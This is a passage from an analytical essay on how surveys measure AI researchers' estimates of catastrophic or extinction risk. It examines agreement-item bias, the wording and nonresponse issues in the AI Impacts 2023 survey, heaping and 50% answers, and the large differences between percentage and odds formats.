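If 10% of respondents agreed automatically and the rest answered sincerely, the 36% agreement that a catastrophe is plausible would mean that 29% of the sincere respondents agreed, or (36 − 10)/90. If 17% agreed automatically, the figure would be 23%, or (36 − 17)/83. These calculations account for people who agree with everything, but not for those who agree only when they have no firm view, and many researchers may have no firm view on catastrophe.

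Careless answers would also inflate the figure, because random answers push agreement with any minority view towards 50%, even if nobody has a tendency to say yes. Suppose one respondent in five answered at random and half of those agreed. If 32.5% of the other respondents agreed, the overall figure would be 36%.

The usual alternative to an agreement item is a question that asks about the quantity directly. For example, a survey can ask people how good their health is, with answers from "excellent" to "bad", instead of asking whether they agree that it is excellent. Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey, which interviews representative samples in many countries. Respondents answered questions on the same subject in different formats, usually about an hour apart, and the researchers used the correlations between answers to estimate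 the quality of each format.

Quality here means the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects the opinion the question is meant to measure. It is the product of reliability, which measures how free the answers are from random error, and validity, which measures how free they are from the effects of the format. Both range from 0 to 1. For an agreement item on whether immigration is bad for the economy, both averaged 0.66, so the quality was 0.66 × 0.66, or about 0.44.

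| Subject | Direct question | Agreement item |
|---|---|---|
| Whether doctors discuss treatment with patients | 0.74 | 0.20 to 0.37 |
| How varied the respondent's work is | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Admitting immigrants from poorer countries | 0.76 to 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.51 |
| Whether immigration is bad or good for the economy | 0.76 | 0.21 to 0.44 |

The figures are averages across 10 to 23 countries. On work, the agreement items were compared with a scale from "not at all true" to "very true", which has the same structure as an agreement item. More answer options didn't improve the agreement items. On immigration and the economy, their quality was 0.44 with five options and 0.21 with eleven. The direct questions were better in nearly every country, and Saris and colleagues advise using them whenever possible. The American National Election Study had also begun replacing agreement items with direct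 questions by the time Lelkes and Weiss published *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015).

There are two reasons for caution in applying this to AI catastrophe. Saris and colleagues acknowledge that earlier comparisons of the formats had given mixed results. More importantly, the direct format had no clear advantage on one of their questions, about how often doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. Its quality was only 0.21, against 0.20 and 0.48 for two agreement versions. Saris and colleagues suspect that respondents didn't know what doctors were hiding. Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is either, so a direct question about it may be more like this one than like the questions about people's own jobs.

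Low quality means that individual answers are a poor guide to individual opinions, but it doesn't show whether the total is too high or too low. Acquiescence and carelessness both suggest that the 36% overstates the share of people who found the catastrophe plausible. However, the European experiments can't be used to calculate a correction for a different question put to NLP researchers.

### The case for agreement items

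Agreement items remain popular with good reason. They save time because researchers can explain the scale once and then use it for any subject. Michael and colleagues could ask about peer review, linguistics, regulation and catastrophe on one four-point scale, and ask for predictions of agreement in the same form each time. With direct questions, they would have needed a separate set of answer options for each statement.

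Respondents also don't need to be good with numbers, though this matters less for people who build statistical models than for the public. A better reason to use words with AI researchers is that words avoid false precision. Teigen notes that even unbiased numerical estimates can look more scientific and exact than they should, and that words are more familiar and flexible. A researcher may have good reasons to take the risk seriously but no reason to choose 5% over 3%. Agreeing that a catastrophe is plausible lets them express that view without inventing a number.

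But this argument only favors words over numbers, and a direct question can use words too. A survey could ask how likely it is that AI will cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century, with answers from "impossible" through "very unlikely" to "almost certain". People would still interpret "very unlikely" differently, but those who thought the catastrophe impossible would no longer give the same answer as those who thought it only improbable. Leaving out numbers might not make the data much worse, either. When Saris and colleagues asked people directly about their work, a choice of four worded answers produced data about as good as a scale from 0 to 10.

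Agreement items are most useful when researchers repeat them. If personal thresholds are stable, they should largely cancel out when the same population answers the same statement again. A rise from 36% to 50% would then be hard to explain by vocabulary alone, provided that the sample was similar and "plausible" hadn't changed its meaning in the debate. Saris and colleagues criticize agreement items but accept that a long-running survey may have to keep them, because switching formats would break the series.

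Comparing groups within one survey is riskier, since one group may agree that a catastrophe is plausible at a lower probability than another. Women agreed more often than men in the NLP Metasurvey, and there is a little evidence that a lower threshold doesn't explain the difference. Budescu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between their volunteers' sex and how they interpreted the IPCC's likelihood words, so the women in NLP may well have been more worried than the men.

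## The AI Impacts probability questions

Probability questions avoid the problem of personal thresholds, because the analyst applies the same cut-off to everyone. But respondents' answers may still depend on how the question describes the event. The analyst can check this with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which Grace and colleagues asked about extinction-level outcomes in four ways.

AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues, including NeurIPS and ICML. It reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses in October 2023, a response rate of 15%. The survey took about 16 minutes, and AI Impacts offered participants $50 after a pilot in which paid invitations drew substantially more responses than unpaid ones. It had also tested new questions in interviews in which, by its own account, people thought aloud about what the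 questions meant.

The journal version of the results came out in October 2025, two years after respondents answered the survey. Grace ran another survey in 2024 but had not published its results when AI Impacts posted its FAQ at the end of October 2025. The Harvard audience's answers in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* can't substitute for those results, because the audience wasn't a sample of AI researchers.

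### Four versions of the question

All respondents received the question about long-run impact and could not skip it. They were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five possible effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. The example given for "extremely good" was "rapid growth in human flourishing", and the example for "extremely bad" was "human extinction".

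Near the end of the survey, each respondent received one of three more direct questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About half gave the probability that "future AI advances" would cause this, and a quarter gave the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it. The remaining quarter answered the first question with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

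| Event | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

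For the three direct questions, Grace and colleagues sometimes describe the last column as the share who gave *more than* 10%.

Answers to every version varied widely. Half of the respondents gave loss of control a probability of 10% or less, but the spread that Grace and colleagues report implies that at least a quarter gave it 29% or more. On long-run impact, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and about one in ten gave it at least 25%.

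On the long-run question, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. An analyst who uses a 5% cut-off would therefore count nearly half of the optimists as concerned. This would be reasonable, since someone can expect AI to go well and still see a serious chance of disaster.

### What random assignment can and cannot show

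Grace and colleagues assigned the three direct questions at random, so the three groups should have held about the same views on average. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording must have caused the difference.

The mean was 16.2% without the 100-year limit and 14.4% with it. Because individual answers varied so much, that difference has a margin of error of about two points and could be due to chance. The share who gave at least 10% fell from 47% to 41%, which is harder to attribute to chance. Some fall is expected, because a catastrophe within 100 years is less likely than a catastrophe at any time. Such a fall isn't a **framing effect**, which is a change in answers caused by wording or answer format when the event stays the same.

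All three direct questions mention extinction, combine it with disempowerment and require a number. Nobody received a version without these features, so comparing the three randomly assigned groups can't show how much each feature raised or lowered the answers.

Comparing the long-run question with the direct ones also can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of order, because everyone answered the long-run question early and a direct question near the end, with other questions about AI in between. Random assignment makes the groups similar to one another, but respondents may still differ from the 85% of researchers who never responded.

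### How a part came out likelier than the whole

AI advances could cause human extinction through loss of control or in other ways, such as someone using AI to design a virus. Extinction from AI advances in general must therefore be at least as probable as extinction from loss of control. Yet the median answer was 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for loss of control.

No respondent contradicted themselves, since each saw only one of the questions. But the groups were alike on average, so the group asked about loss of control should have given numbers no higher than the other group's. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were identical to those in the earlier surveys, and in 2022 the medians were also 5% and 10%, though only 149 and 162 people answered the two questions that year.

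Part of the explanation is **heaping**, the bunching of answers on round numbers such as 5%, 10% and 50%. Few people answer 7% or 8%, so a small shift in opinion can make the median jump from 5% to 10%. Suppose 53 of 100 respondents give 5% or less and 47 give 10% or more, with many at exactly 5% or 10%. The median is 5%. If four people move from 5% to 10%, 51 respondents give 10% or more, and the median doubles to 10% while the mean rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

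The real answers differed in much the same way. When asked about AI advances in general, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, just too few to bring the median up to 10%. When asked about loss of control, 51% did, which was just enough. A four-point gap between groups of this size could be due to chance, so the doubling of the median is weak evidence that respondents thought loss of control more dangerous.

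Heaping can't explain the difference in means, however. The mean for loss of control was 3.2 percentage points higher, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. Most of the gap must come from respondents who answered well above 10%. So the wording probably raised the answers, though by much less than the medians suggest.

One possible reason is that "inability to control" gives respondents a specific scenario to imagine. Psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed scenario more probable than a broader event that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. If that happened here, the higher answer was a framing effect, because a narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one that includes it.

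Some respondents may instead have taken the loss of control as given and estimated only how likely extinction would then be. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that humans will be unable to control advanced AI, and a 20% chance of extinction if so. The probability of extinction through loss of control is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%, but a researcher who read the question this way would answer 20%. That answer would be coherent, but it would address a different question from the one Grace and colleagues meant to ask. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

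This oddity weakens one of Grace's arguments in AI Impacts' FAQ. Grace reasons that if some respondents put the risk at 5% or more within 100 years, and others put it at 5% or more from a specific cause, then the group as a whole must put the total risk at 5% or more. By the same reasoning, the 10% median for loss of control would imply a median of at least 10% for all causes. But when Grace and colleagues asked about all causes directly, the median was 5%. The argument depends on researchers rating a broader risk at least as high as a narrower one it includes, and they don't reliably do this. The direct question about all causes still supports the claim that the median is at least 5%.

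### Assuming powerful AI, and what counts as "extremely bad"

The answers to the long-run question are similarly puzzling, because their mean was 9%, against 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances. Two features of the question should have produced higher answers than the direct questions did. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should raise their estimates of extinction if they think less capable AI is less dangerous. "Extremely bad" is also a broader category than extinction or disempowerment, since it could include a world of permanent misery.

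The assumption alone makes these two means hard to reconcile. If a researcher is 90% sure that high-level machine intelligence will exist one day, and gives extinction a 9% chance if it does, that case contributes 0.9 × 9%, or 8.1%, to the total risk. To reach 16.2%, the researcher would need another 8.1% from the remaining 10% chance that such machines never exist. AI would have to have an 81% chance of causing extinction in a world where nobody ever builds them, which almost nobody believes.

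Nearly everyone answered both kinds of question, so differences between the samples can't explain the gap. The same people gave an average of 9% on the long-run question and then about 17% across the three direct ones.

The answer format is a more likely cause. The long-run question had respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, so someone who gave 50% to an extremely bad outcome had only 50% left for everything from flourishing to mild harm. The direct questions asked only about extinction or disempowerment, and a respondent could enter 50% without considering what else might happen. The long-run format would mainly lower the high answers, which fits the results, since the median was the same as on the direct question about AI advances in general. The order of the questions may also have contributed, because respondents had spent longer thinking about AI by the time they reached the direct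 ones.

Naming human extinction as the example of "extremely bad" may have raised some respondents' probabilities by bringing extinction to mind when they wouldn't otherwise have considered it. It may have lowered others' by setting a very high standard for the category, so that someone who fears a lasting dictatorship built on AI may decide that this is merely "on balance bad". Grace and colleagues did not test a version without the example, so nobody knows which effect was larger.

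Grace and colleagues suggest that because the answers to all four questions were close, most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined may have involved extinction or severe disempowerment. This closeness is weak support, since the medians are close but the means are not. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace is more cautious and says it isn't entirely clear what outcomes respondents had in mind.

The direct questions are also ambiguous because they combine extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who gives extinction a 1% chance and permanent disempowerment a 9% chance should answer 10%, and so should one who gives extinction 10% and disempowerment 0%. Grace and colleagues chose the broader wording because they were interested in any scenario that would effectively end humanity, including ones that leave people alive. Grace acknowledges that the results don't show how much of the probability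 was for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests it was a small part.

The headlines in January 2024 mostly ignored the distinction. According to Scientific American's summary, they reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The closest question was about AI advances in general, and a respondent could have answered 5% while thinking that literal extinction was almost impossible.

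### Thomas Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "existential-risk perspective", and argued that asking them this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. Dietterich thought that almost any answer to those questions could support alarming conclusions.

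Dietterich is right that the assumption makes the long-run answers hard to use as forecasts. A researcher who thinks such machines are impossible has no sensible way to fill in the five percentages, yet analysts count that researcher's answers anyway. But the assumption doesn't explain why researchers gave such high numbers, because the three direct questions don't include it and the mean answers to them were all higher.

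A journalist could write a frightening headline about a 1% median as easily as about a 5% one. That has more to do with the subject than with the survey, since most people would find a 1% chance of extinction frightening. Respondents who thought the idea absurd could answer 0%.

The claim that naming extinction promotes the idea is harder to assess. Seeing the word in a serious survey may lead respondents to treat extinction as a real possibility, and to give it a probability of a few percent out of politeness or caution. Grace and colleagues can't rule this out by comparing their questions, because all four name extinction. A better test would ask some respondents to list the most important long-run effects of AI, without suggesting any, and give each a probability.

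Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the survey. Van Erven complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. Two of the direct questions partly address this complaint, as one names a cause and the other sets a time limit. The time limit lowered the answers a little, but naming a cause seems to have raised them. More specific questions would be easier to interpret, but they wouldn't necessarily make researchers look less worried.

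Other critics pointed to the survey's partial funding by Open Philanthropy, which promotes effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace replies that such funding was easy to find, so there was little reason to please funders, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. This exchange doesn't settle whether the wording of the questions changed anyone's answer.

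Grace responds to the criticism of the topic by arguing that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. This is a good reason to ask about extinction, but it doesn't settle how to word the question.

### Who stayed away

If researchers who dislike the subject tend to refuse to take part, as Dietterich did, the remaining answers will make the field look more worried than it is.

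In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, up from 73% in 2022, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if the people who dropped out or skipped the direct question were the least worried of all.

Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%, the share of people who gave at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would drop just below 5%. That assumption is extreme, since people abandon surveys for many reasons, but it shows that this kind of bias could affect the result.

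The largest group is the roughly 15,700 people with working addresses who gave no answers. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so the extinction questions probably weren't the reason most of them didn't respond. But it also linked to past surveys and named some of the organizers, and Dietterich evidently knew the earlier surveys. In 2024, Grace provided a link where people who declined could explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have.

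Twelve replies are far too few for an estimate, but they suggest a calculation. Suppose one in ten nonrespondents skipped the survey because they dismissed the risk, and would have answered below 5%, while the rest resembled the respondents. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5% would fall from 58% to 53%, and the share who gave it at least 10% would fall from 38% to 35%. For the first share to drop below half, about one in six nonrespondents would need to have skipped the survey for this reason. That is possible, but nothing in the survey suggests it.

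The opposite bias, in which worried researchers are more eager to respond, seems to have had little effect on the median. The median on the direct questions was still 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote their views on the subject.

Grace and colleagues report that 71% of respondents who had thought more about the subject gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but also that the median answer among people who had thought more was 5%. These figures can't both be right if they describe the same group, because if 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median must be above 10%.

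Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that senior researchers might be too busy to respond. Grace and colleagues found that authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average author they contacted. This hardly affects the results, since 59% of the highly cited respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, compared with 58% of all respondents. Among people who had worked in their field for 20 years or more, the share was 48%.

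Mitchell also criticized the choice of venues, which left out conferences on AI and ethics. A higher response rate wouldn't help with this, because Grace and colleagues never invited people who published only at those conferences.

### What consistent answers prove

The answers were similar across questions, years and groups of researchers, which Grace and colleagues regard as "robust evidence" that most AI researchers thought there was a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. On every question, at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more, so if nontrivial means at least 5%, the survey supports this claim well for the people who responded.

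The answers are less consistent by measures other than the median. The highest mean is more than twice the lowest, and the share who gave at least 10% ranges from 38% to 51%. The medians are stable partly because so many people choose 5% that the median can stay there while other answers change.

Consistent answers also can't reveal an error that affects all the questions equally, such as any inflation from naming extinction.

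Elsewhere in the survey, Grace and colleagues varied the question format more drastically. They asked a randomly chosen half of the respondents for the number of years until high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of being feasible. They gave the other half fixed dates and asked for the probability that it would be feasible by each one. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first format and 34 years away with the second. Similar answers to similar extinction questions are therefore weak evidence that a very different question would get a similar answer.

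Whether researchers agree that an outcome is plausible depends both on how probable they think it is and on their threshold for calling it plausible. Probability questions don't measure that threshold, even if the answers match researchers' credences exactly. Suppose Grace and colleagues had asked the same respondents whether an extremely bad outcome was plausible. Their answers to the long-run question imply that 58% would agree if everyone's threshold were 5%, but only about 10% would if it were 25%. Further probability questions with the same results wouldn't narrow that range.

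## How far a stated probability can be trusted

If everyone's threshold for "plausible" were 5%, 58% of machine-learning authors would call an extremely bad outcome plausible. This calculation assumes that each author already had a probability in mind and reported it. But nobody could skip the probability question, so an author who had never considered the chance of human extinction had to come up with a number on the spot.

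A probability that someone works out on the spot can still be informative. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) cites evidence from a long-running American survey in which people estimated their own chances of survival. The average answers were very close to official life tables, and individual answers predicted who would live longer. Few respondents can have had a figure in mind beforehand. They probably based their answers on what they knew about their age, health and habits. AI researchers have much less relevant information when they estimate the chance of extinction.

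*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median answer rose from the 40–60% range to 70% after the Harvard event. This suggests that the first answers weren't firm, though it doesn't prove they were meaningless, since good arguments should change people's minds.

A number can also conflict with what the same person says in words. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist, recalls a podcast interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan said she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction, then put it at about 15%. An analyst who counted anyone with an estimate above 10% as concerned would include Khan.

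### Heaping and the range below 1%

Rounding does little harm in the middle of the scale, where answering 50% instead of 47% raises the estimate by about a sixteenth. Near zero, it can change the estimate by orders of magnitude. A researcher who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 but answers 1% has multiplied it by ten. One who thinks it is one in a million, but answers 1% because 0% sounds like "impossible", has multiplied it by 10,000.

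Respondents could avoid this by using decimals, but they rarely do. When Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked about 1,800 Dutch adults to type in the probabilities of various events, including dying of flu after having a flu shot, hardly any of the answers contained a decimal.

An answer of 0% is ambiguous too. It may come from someone who feels invulnerable or from someone rounding down a small chance (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer, 2011, *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*). In a survey about AI, 0% could mean "impossible" or "one in 10,000", and 1% could mean "one in 100" or "I can't rule it out".

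None of this affects who counts as concerned at a 10% cut-off, because all these people gave answers far below it. But it matters a lot to anyone using the answers to decide how much to spend on prevention. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction corresponds to 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance to 8,000.

### When 50% means "I don't know"

In the 1990s, researchers noticed that surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, produced a suspicious number of answers of exactly 50%. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) traced the excess to questions that asked people to supply their own number. The excess vanished when respondents saw a scale marked with the possible answers. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded that some people write "50" to mean "fifty-fifty", in the sense of having no idea.

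De Bruin and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, found more of these answers among children, among adults with less education or weaker number skills, and when people felt they had little control over the event. They found fewer when they asked what percentage of a population would suffer some harm, instead of how likely one person was to suffer it. AI researchers are well educated and good with numbers, but few can feel that they control whether humanity survives. A question about extinction also can't be reworded to ask for a percentage of cases, because there is only one humanity.

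To find out what people meant by 50%, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to estimate their chance of living or dying in the next ten years. They also asked whether the answer was a good estimate or the person didn't know. People were more likely to say they didn't know after answering 50% than after giving another number. Answers from people who said they didn't know were also less closely related to their age and health.

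In the Dutch study, the largest test of answer formats, Bruine de Bruin and Carman randomly assigned 5,366 people to type a number, click on a line from 0% to 100%, or click on a line and then adjust their answer in a magnified view of that part of the line. The table shows how often people gave the suspect answers across 18 questions, after rounding to whole percentages.

| Format | Answered 50% | Answered 0% | Answered 0%, 50% or 100% |
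|---|---|---|---|
| Typed number | 13% | 13% | 32% |
| Line | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Line with magnifier | 8% | 8% | 20% |

When people typed their answers, even the more numerate half of the sample answered "50%" to 10% of the questions, compared with 15% for the less numerate half.

A few very high answers can distort a mean badly. People who typed their answers put the chance of catching flu that winter and dying of it, even with a flu shot, at 9.7% on average. The real chance is far lower. More than half of the answers to this question were 0%, 50% or 100%, so a minority of very high answers probably accounts for much of the average.

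The AI Impacts results may contain the same distortion. Suppose one in ten of the researchers asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances answered 50% because they had no idea. Excluding those answers would lower the mean from 16.2% to 12.4%, and the share who gave at least 10% from 47% to 41%. The median would probably stay at 5%. In *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) devised two ways to estimate and redistribute excess 50% answers after a survey, and applied them to experts' judgments about groundwater pollution. An analyst could try these methods on the AI Impacts data.

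### The same people, almost a million times less worried

The most striking evidence against taking small percentages literally comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts. In 2022 it held a tournament on threats to humanity's survival (described in Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*) and also surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through the online platform Prolific. The graduates came largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute.

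The graduates first gave their answers as percentages. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in X in the phrase "1-in-X chance".

| Event before 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
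|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The two median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differ by almost six orders of magnitude. The first implies that extinction is 6,000 times as likely as a given person's death by lightning, and the second implies that it is one-hundredth as likely.

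The institute asked for odds instead of percentages and also showed examples, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. The examples influenced some people. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger says that when the institute later removed the lowest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have been bad at judging small probabilities, or they may have meant that the risk was as low as it could be.

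The percentages may be much too high for people who only meant "very unlikely", but the odds look much too low, so it would be a mistake to treat the odds as people's real opinion and the percentages as the error. A 1-in-15-million chance of extinction by 2100 has to cover nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids as well as AI. If that risk stayed constant, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, which is longer than animals have existed.

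The comparison between risks changed far less between formats. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first format and 50% in the second. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) suggests that comparative judgments may be robust because small random disturbances often don't change them. But it also notes that people's comparisons routinely violate basic rules of probability, much as the AI Impacts answers about loss of control did.

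### Would AI researchers do the same?

The effect might well be smaller among AI researchers. They work with probabilities, and many had formed a view on extinction before anyone surveyed them. Someone who has defended a 5% estimate to colleagues is less likely to switch to one in a million after reading about lightning.

Grace and colleagues also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, although the size of the difference is unclear because their figures for this group conflict. If careless answering were the main reason for high percentages, more thought should have lowered them. But worried people may choose to think about the subject more, and a person can study AI risk for years without learning to tell a chance of one in 100 from one in 100,000.

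Experts in a subject can still be bad at estimating its small probabilities. *Is expert opinion reliable when estimating transition probabilities?* compared medical experts' estimates of how liver disease progresses in hepatitis C patients against the actual rates. Their overestimation was clearest for a group of patients whose true probabilities were around 1% or lower, perhaps because the experts saw such events too rarely. AI researchers estimating the probability of human extinction have even less experience to draw on, since it has never happened.

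Wording also affects AI researchers' forecasts on other topics. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but gave the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. The dates should be close, since occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues caution that the questions also differed in their instructions and in what came before them.

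When Karger gave the 80,000 Hours interview, the institute had not yet tried the odds format on experts or on superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Even if the format lowered researchers' answers by a factor of only 600, a thousandth of its effect on the public, a median of 5% would become one in 12,000.

### Why nobody can check the answers

Researchers usually judge forecasters by comparing their forecasts with what happens. If it rains on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated. Checking calibration takes many forecasts whose outcomes are known within a reasonable time. Extinction can happen only once, and most people who make forecasts for 2100 will die before then.

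Even humanity's survival to 2100 would be weak evidence about which estimate of extinction risk was better. Survival is only about 1.05 times as probable with a risk of one in 30 million as with a risk of 5%. Estimates for other rare events are hard to check for the same reason, since a long list of one-in-a-billion events will almost certainly contain none that happen.

Rewards for accuracy fail too. Suppose a survey promises a payment of 1 − (q − x)² dollars, where q is the probability a respondent states, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A respondent whose credence is p expects to receive

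(1 − p)(1 − q²) + p(1 − (1 − q)²).

A proper scoring rule pays respondents based on the probability they state and whether the event happens. A respondent's expected payment is highest when the stated probability, q, equals the probability they actually believe, p, so they do best by being honest. This doesn't work for extinction, because money is worthless afterwards. Only the payment for the case where humanity survives matters, and it is highest when q is 0, whatever the respondent believes. A bet on extinction has the same flaw, because the winner can't collect.

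Forecasts of nearer events might help test forecasts of extinction, if people who worry about extinction predict the next few years differently from people who don't. The institute compared the third of tournament participants most worried about AI with the third least worried. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger says that the two groups' median short-run forecasts hardly differed, so the outcomes of those events may not show which group was right about extinction.

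Some long-range forecasts can be checked. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 over periods of up to 25 years, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation. But many countries could have acquired nuclear weapons, so the forecasters had many chances to be right or wrong.

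*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes scoring people partly on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. This produces scores within weeks and rewards forecasters for understanding views they reject, but it can't expose an error that everyone shares. If most people write 5% when they mean "very unlikely", the best prediction of their answers is 5%.

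### Better ways to ask

One remedy is a scale that gives more space to small probabilities. The original magnifier scale enlarged the range from 0% to 1% and divided it logarithmically, so each step down meant a probability ten times smaller. Its designers tested it on about 200 people, who put the chance of having sextuplets at around one in 100 on an ordinary scale and one in 100,000 on the magnified one. Their estimates for common events, such as catching a cold, were the same on both scales.

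Later results for the magnifier scale were less encouraging. Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale*, found that it lowered people's answers for likely events as well, which suggests that drawing attention to small numbers makes people choose smaller ones. The difference between scales disappeared when participants received figures for the actual risk, but no such figures exist for AI catastrophe. Mixing two kinds of scale can also confuse people. According to IMI PROTECT's *An example of magnifying effect on a risk scale*, they may see a fall from one in 10 to one in 100 as equal to a fall from one in 100 to one in 1,000.

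A safer version shows everyone an ordinary scale and offers finer options only to those who answer between 0% and 1%. Bruine de Bruin and Carman report that this reduced the number of 0% answers in an earlier study of swine flu and made the answers better predictors of people's attitudes and behavior. It would be easy to add to a survey of AI researchers, and it wouldn't push someone who believes the probability is 20% towards a lower number. It wouldn't help with people who answer 5% when they mean "very unlikely", since they wouldn't see the finer options.

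Comparisons with known risks could help these people. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, Rodriguez revised the guess to one in 70,000, close to Karger's answer of around one in 50,000. This is only one example, and Karger didn't yet know whether comparisons help on average. The institute was testing this on rare events with known frequencies.

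The choice of comparisons would be a problem in an AI survey, because people tend to give lower probabilities when the list contains rare events, such as lightning strikes, than when it contains likelier ones, such as coin flips and car accidents. Randomly assigning respondents to different lists would at least show how large this effect is.

Ranges avoid false precision, but they don't remove the other problems. Grace and colleagues used them when they asked how likely it was that an argument for explosive technological progress was broadly correct. The median answer was "even chance (41–60%)", which someone with no idea would probably also choose. A more informative approach is to ask each respondent for a best estimate and the lowest and highest reasonable values, as Budescu and colleagues did with the climate terms. This would distinguish a researcher who answers "5%, between 4% and 7%"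 from one who answers "5%, between 0% and 60%".

Surveys can also ask people whether their number is a real estimate. This identified the less valid answers in the study of survival chances, but it might leave few usable answers about AI. When Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked people in the Netherlands to explain their estimates, even the more numerate half said "no one can know the chances" about half the time, though the questions concerned only their own health.

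### The case for asking for a number anyway

Agreement items share these difficulties, since a researcher with no settled credence must also improvise when deciding whether a catastrophe is plausible. But even a poor number is easier to examine than a word like "plausible", which is so vague that someone who chooses it can accept any comparison without changing their mind. Someone who answers 5% can be asked whether they really think a catastrophe is more likely than rolling a double six, which has a chance of just under 3%. They may then lower their answer or explain why they stand by it.

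Numbers also convey more of what the speaker means. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 people. Readers came closer to the intended meaning, and distinguished better between low and high probabilities, when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. Precision can be worth keeping even when it looks excessive. Researchers found that rounding 764,448 geopolitical forecasts to coarser values consistently made them less accurate.

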